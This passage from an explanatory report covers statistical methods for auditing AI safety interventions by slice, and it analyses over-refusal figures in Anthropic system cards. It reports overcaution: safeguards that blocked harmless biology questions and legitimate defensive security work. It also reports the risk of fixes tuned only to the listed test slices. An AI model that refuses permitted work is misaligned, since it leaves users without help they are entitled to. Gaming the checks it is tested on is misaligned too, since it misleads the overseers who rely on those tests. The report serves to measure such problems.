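4. Choose a threshold that few decoys pass, and select the real properties that pass it.
5. Recalculate the difference in the holdout set. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

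If *R* of the *L* real properties and *D* of the *K* decoys pass a threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(*L*/*K*) × *D*/*R*

Suppose there are 40 properties and 100 decoys, and five properties and ten decoys pass a threshold of 20 points. The estimated share of false findings is then (40/100) × (10/5) = 0.8. If four properties and one decoy pass at 30 points, the estimate falls to (40/100) × (1/4) = 0.1. JANUS uses the lowest threshold with an estimate of 0.1 or less.

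The researchers first tried this on 160 questions built to contain a known difficulty. Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and some questions required three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS reported this pattern, four close variants of it, and one other pattern.

SliceLine found groups with high error rates in the samples from MuSiQue and LongBench v2, but JANUS reported nothing on the same samples. A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows why such findings need caution. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points, but only one of them clearly beat the decoys, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 in the holdout set.

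But JANUS also misses most real patterns of moderate size. In simulations with similar numbers of questions, it confirmed a true 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. It caught a pattern in 80% of simulations only when the difference was at least about 36 points, or about 46 for the LongBench setup. It would almost always have missed the 10-point excess loss for dialect speakers in the earlier example. So finding nothing in a search of this size is very weak evidence that an intervention did no local damage.

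The decoys may be unnecessary. An ordinary permutation test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at *q* = 0.10 selected the same six patterns and gave fewer false reports. In simulated LongBench audits with no real patterns, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for the ordinary test. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the JANUS rate to under 4%. The holdout check matters more, since it cut false reports by more than half for both methods.

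Suspected slices are easier to test in language models than in medical images, because a developer can write new prompts for them. If a search suggests that an intervention hurt performance on questions about snake venom, giving both versions of the model a hundred new questions can detect a 10-point fall with about 80% power. Because the new prompts played no part in the search, the developer can test the slice as if it had been named in advance, without correcting for the thousands of combinations the search examined.

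### What Anthropic's system cards report

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of over-refusal with harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. That makes 112 combinations, but the card gives a single rate for each model and each way of using it:

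| Model | Refused through the API (%) | Refused on claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

These rates are low enough to rule out some kinds of damage. If every language had the same number of prompts and all of Fable 5.1's refusals on claude.ai were in one language, the model would still have refused only 2.4% of the prompts in that language. Narrower slices could have much higher refusal rates. If all the refusals were in one combination, such as one policy area in Hindi, the rate there would be 38%.

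More importantly, Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Fable 5 therefore has an over-refusal rate of 0.01% in this table, although it launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The figure correctly describes the model without those safeguards, but not what a biology student would have experienced. The test also covers only widely spoken languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), so the average gives no weight to languages like Yoruba.

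On harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, and according to the card, most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. The card could include a similar sentence about harmless prompts with almost no extra work.

The card covers cybersecurity in more detail. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how often each newer model's safeguards blocked them. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The card also separates searches for flaws in source code, which mostly help defenders, from searches in compiled programs, which more often help attackers. The test is good practice because it covers a named slice, keeps the safeguards on, and uses requests from real use. Its main weakness is that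 the language model has to recognize a defensive purpose from the text alone.

For Sonnet 5, too, Anthropic reported security work in its coding agent separately. The model refused malicious requests there much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate requests more often.

Anthropic also publishes one large matched comparison between groups, which tests its models for political even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair are for the same thing, but from opposite political sides. The same design would work for dialects, religions or nationalities.

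### Objections to testing by slice

Testing 100 slices with 100 prompts each, on two versions of a model, produces 20,000 replies. Generating and grading them automatically is a small expense for a company that trains large models. Good prompts cost more. Native speakers had to correct the translations in TukaBench, and 15 experts wrote the 542 prompts in BioTIER. A developer can limit the cost by starting with subject scores from benchmarks it already runs and paying for new prompts only where those scores, or complaints, suggest a problem.

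The number of possible slices is also unlimited. Khorramrouz and Levy found that refusal rates for pairs of identities did not follow simply from the rates for each identity, so even a complete list of single groups would miss something. Testing a list of slices therefore can't prove that a model has no local damage, but the evidence so far supports testing some slices first, especially harmless topics close to the target of an intervention. Publishing the list also lets people outside the company see what is missing.

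Small groups are harder to test because finer slices contain less data. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, divided prompts from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, into 400 topics. The dataset has 135,634 votes on 53 models, but each model appears in only about 13 votes per topic on average. The team tried between 100 and 600 topics and found that any two models became steadily harder to tell apart as the number of topics increased.

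A common remedy is to pull each noisy estimate towards the average of all slices. Suppose one slice's score fell by 12 points with a standard error of 6, while the average fall across slices was 2 points and the true changes vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4. The slice's own result then gets a weight of 4²/(4² + 6²) = 0.31, and the adjusted estimate is a fall of about 5 points. This adjustment reduces error on average, but it can hide the damage that slice tests are meant to find. It is reasonable to use the adjusted estimates to decide which slices to examine next, but they are poor evidence that a small group is unharmed. For such a group, it is better to write more prompts or report the wide interval as it is.

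Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each slice. About 30% of the LMArena prompts concern programming and software, so the overall ranking largely reflects what developers like. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose slices and set their own weights, and tested it with ten people. If scores for safety interventions were published by slice, users could weight those too. A hospital, for example, could give medical questions most of the weight and ignore programming.

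Finally, a developer may fix only the listed slices. Ko and colleagues found an extreme case in unlearning, where the questions used to check for side effects were the same ones that training had protected. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some test prompts out of training, replacing them regularly, and testing a few neighbouring slices that are not on the list. For example, if a developer adds harmless virology questions to the training data and the model's virology answers recover, questions about toxicology or parasites would show whether the repair extended beyond virology.
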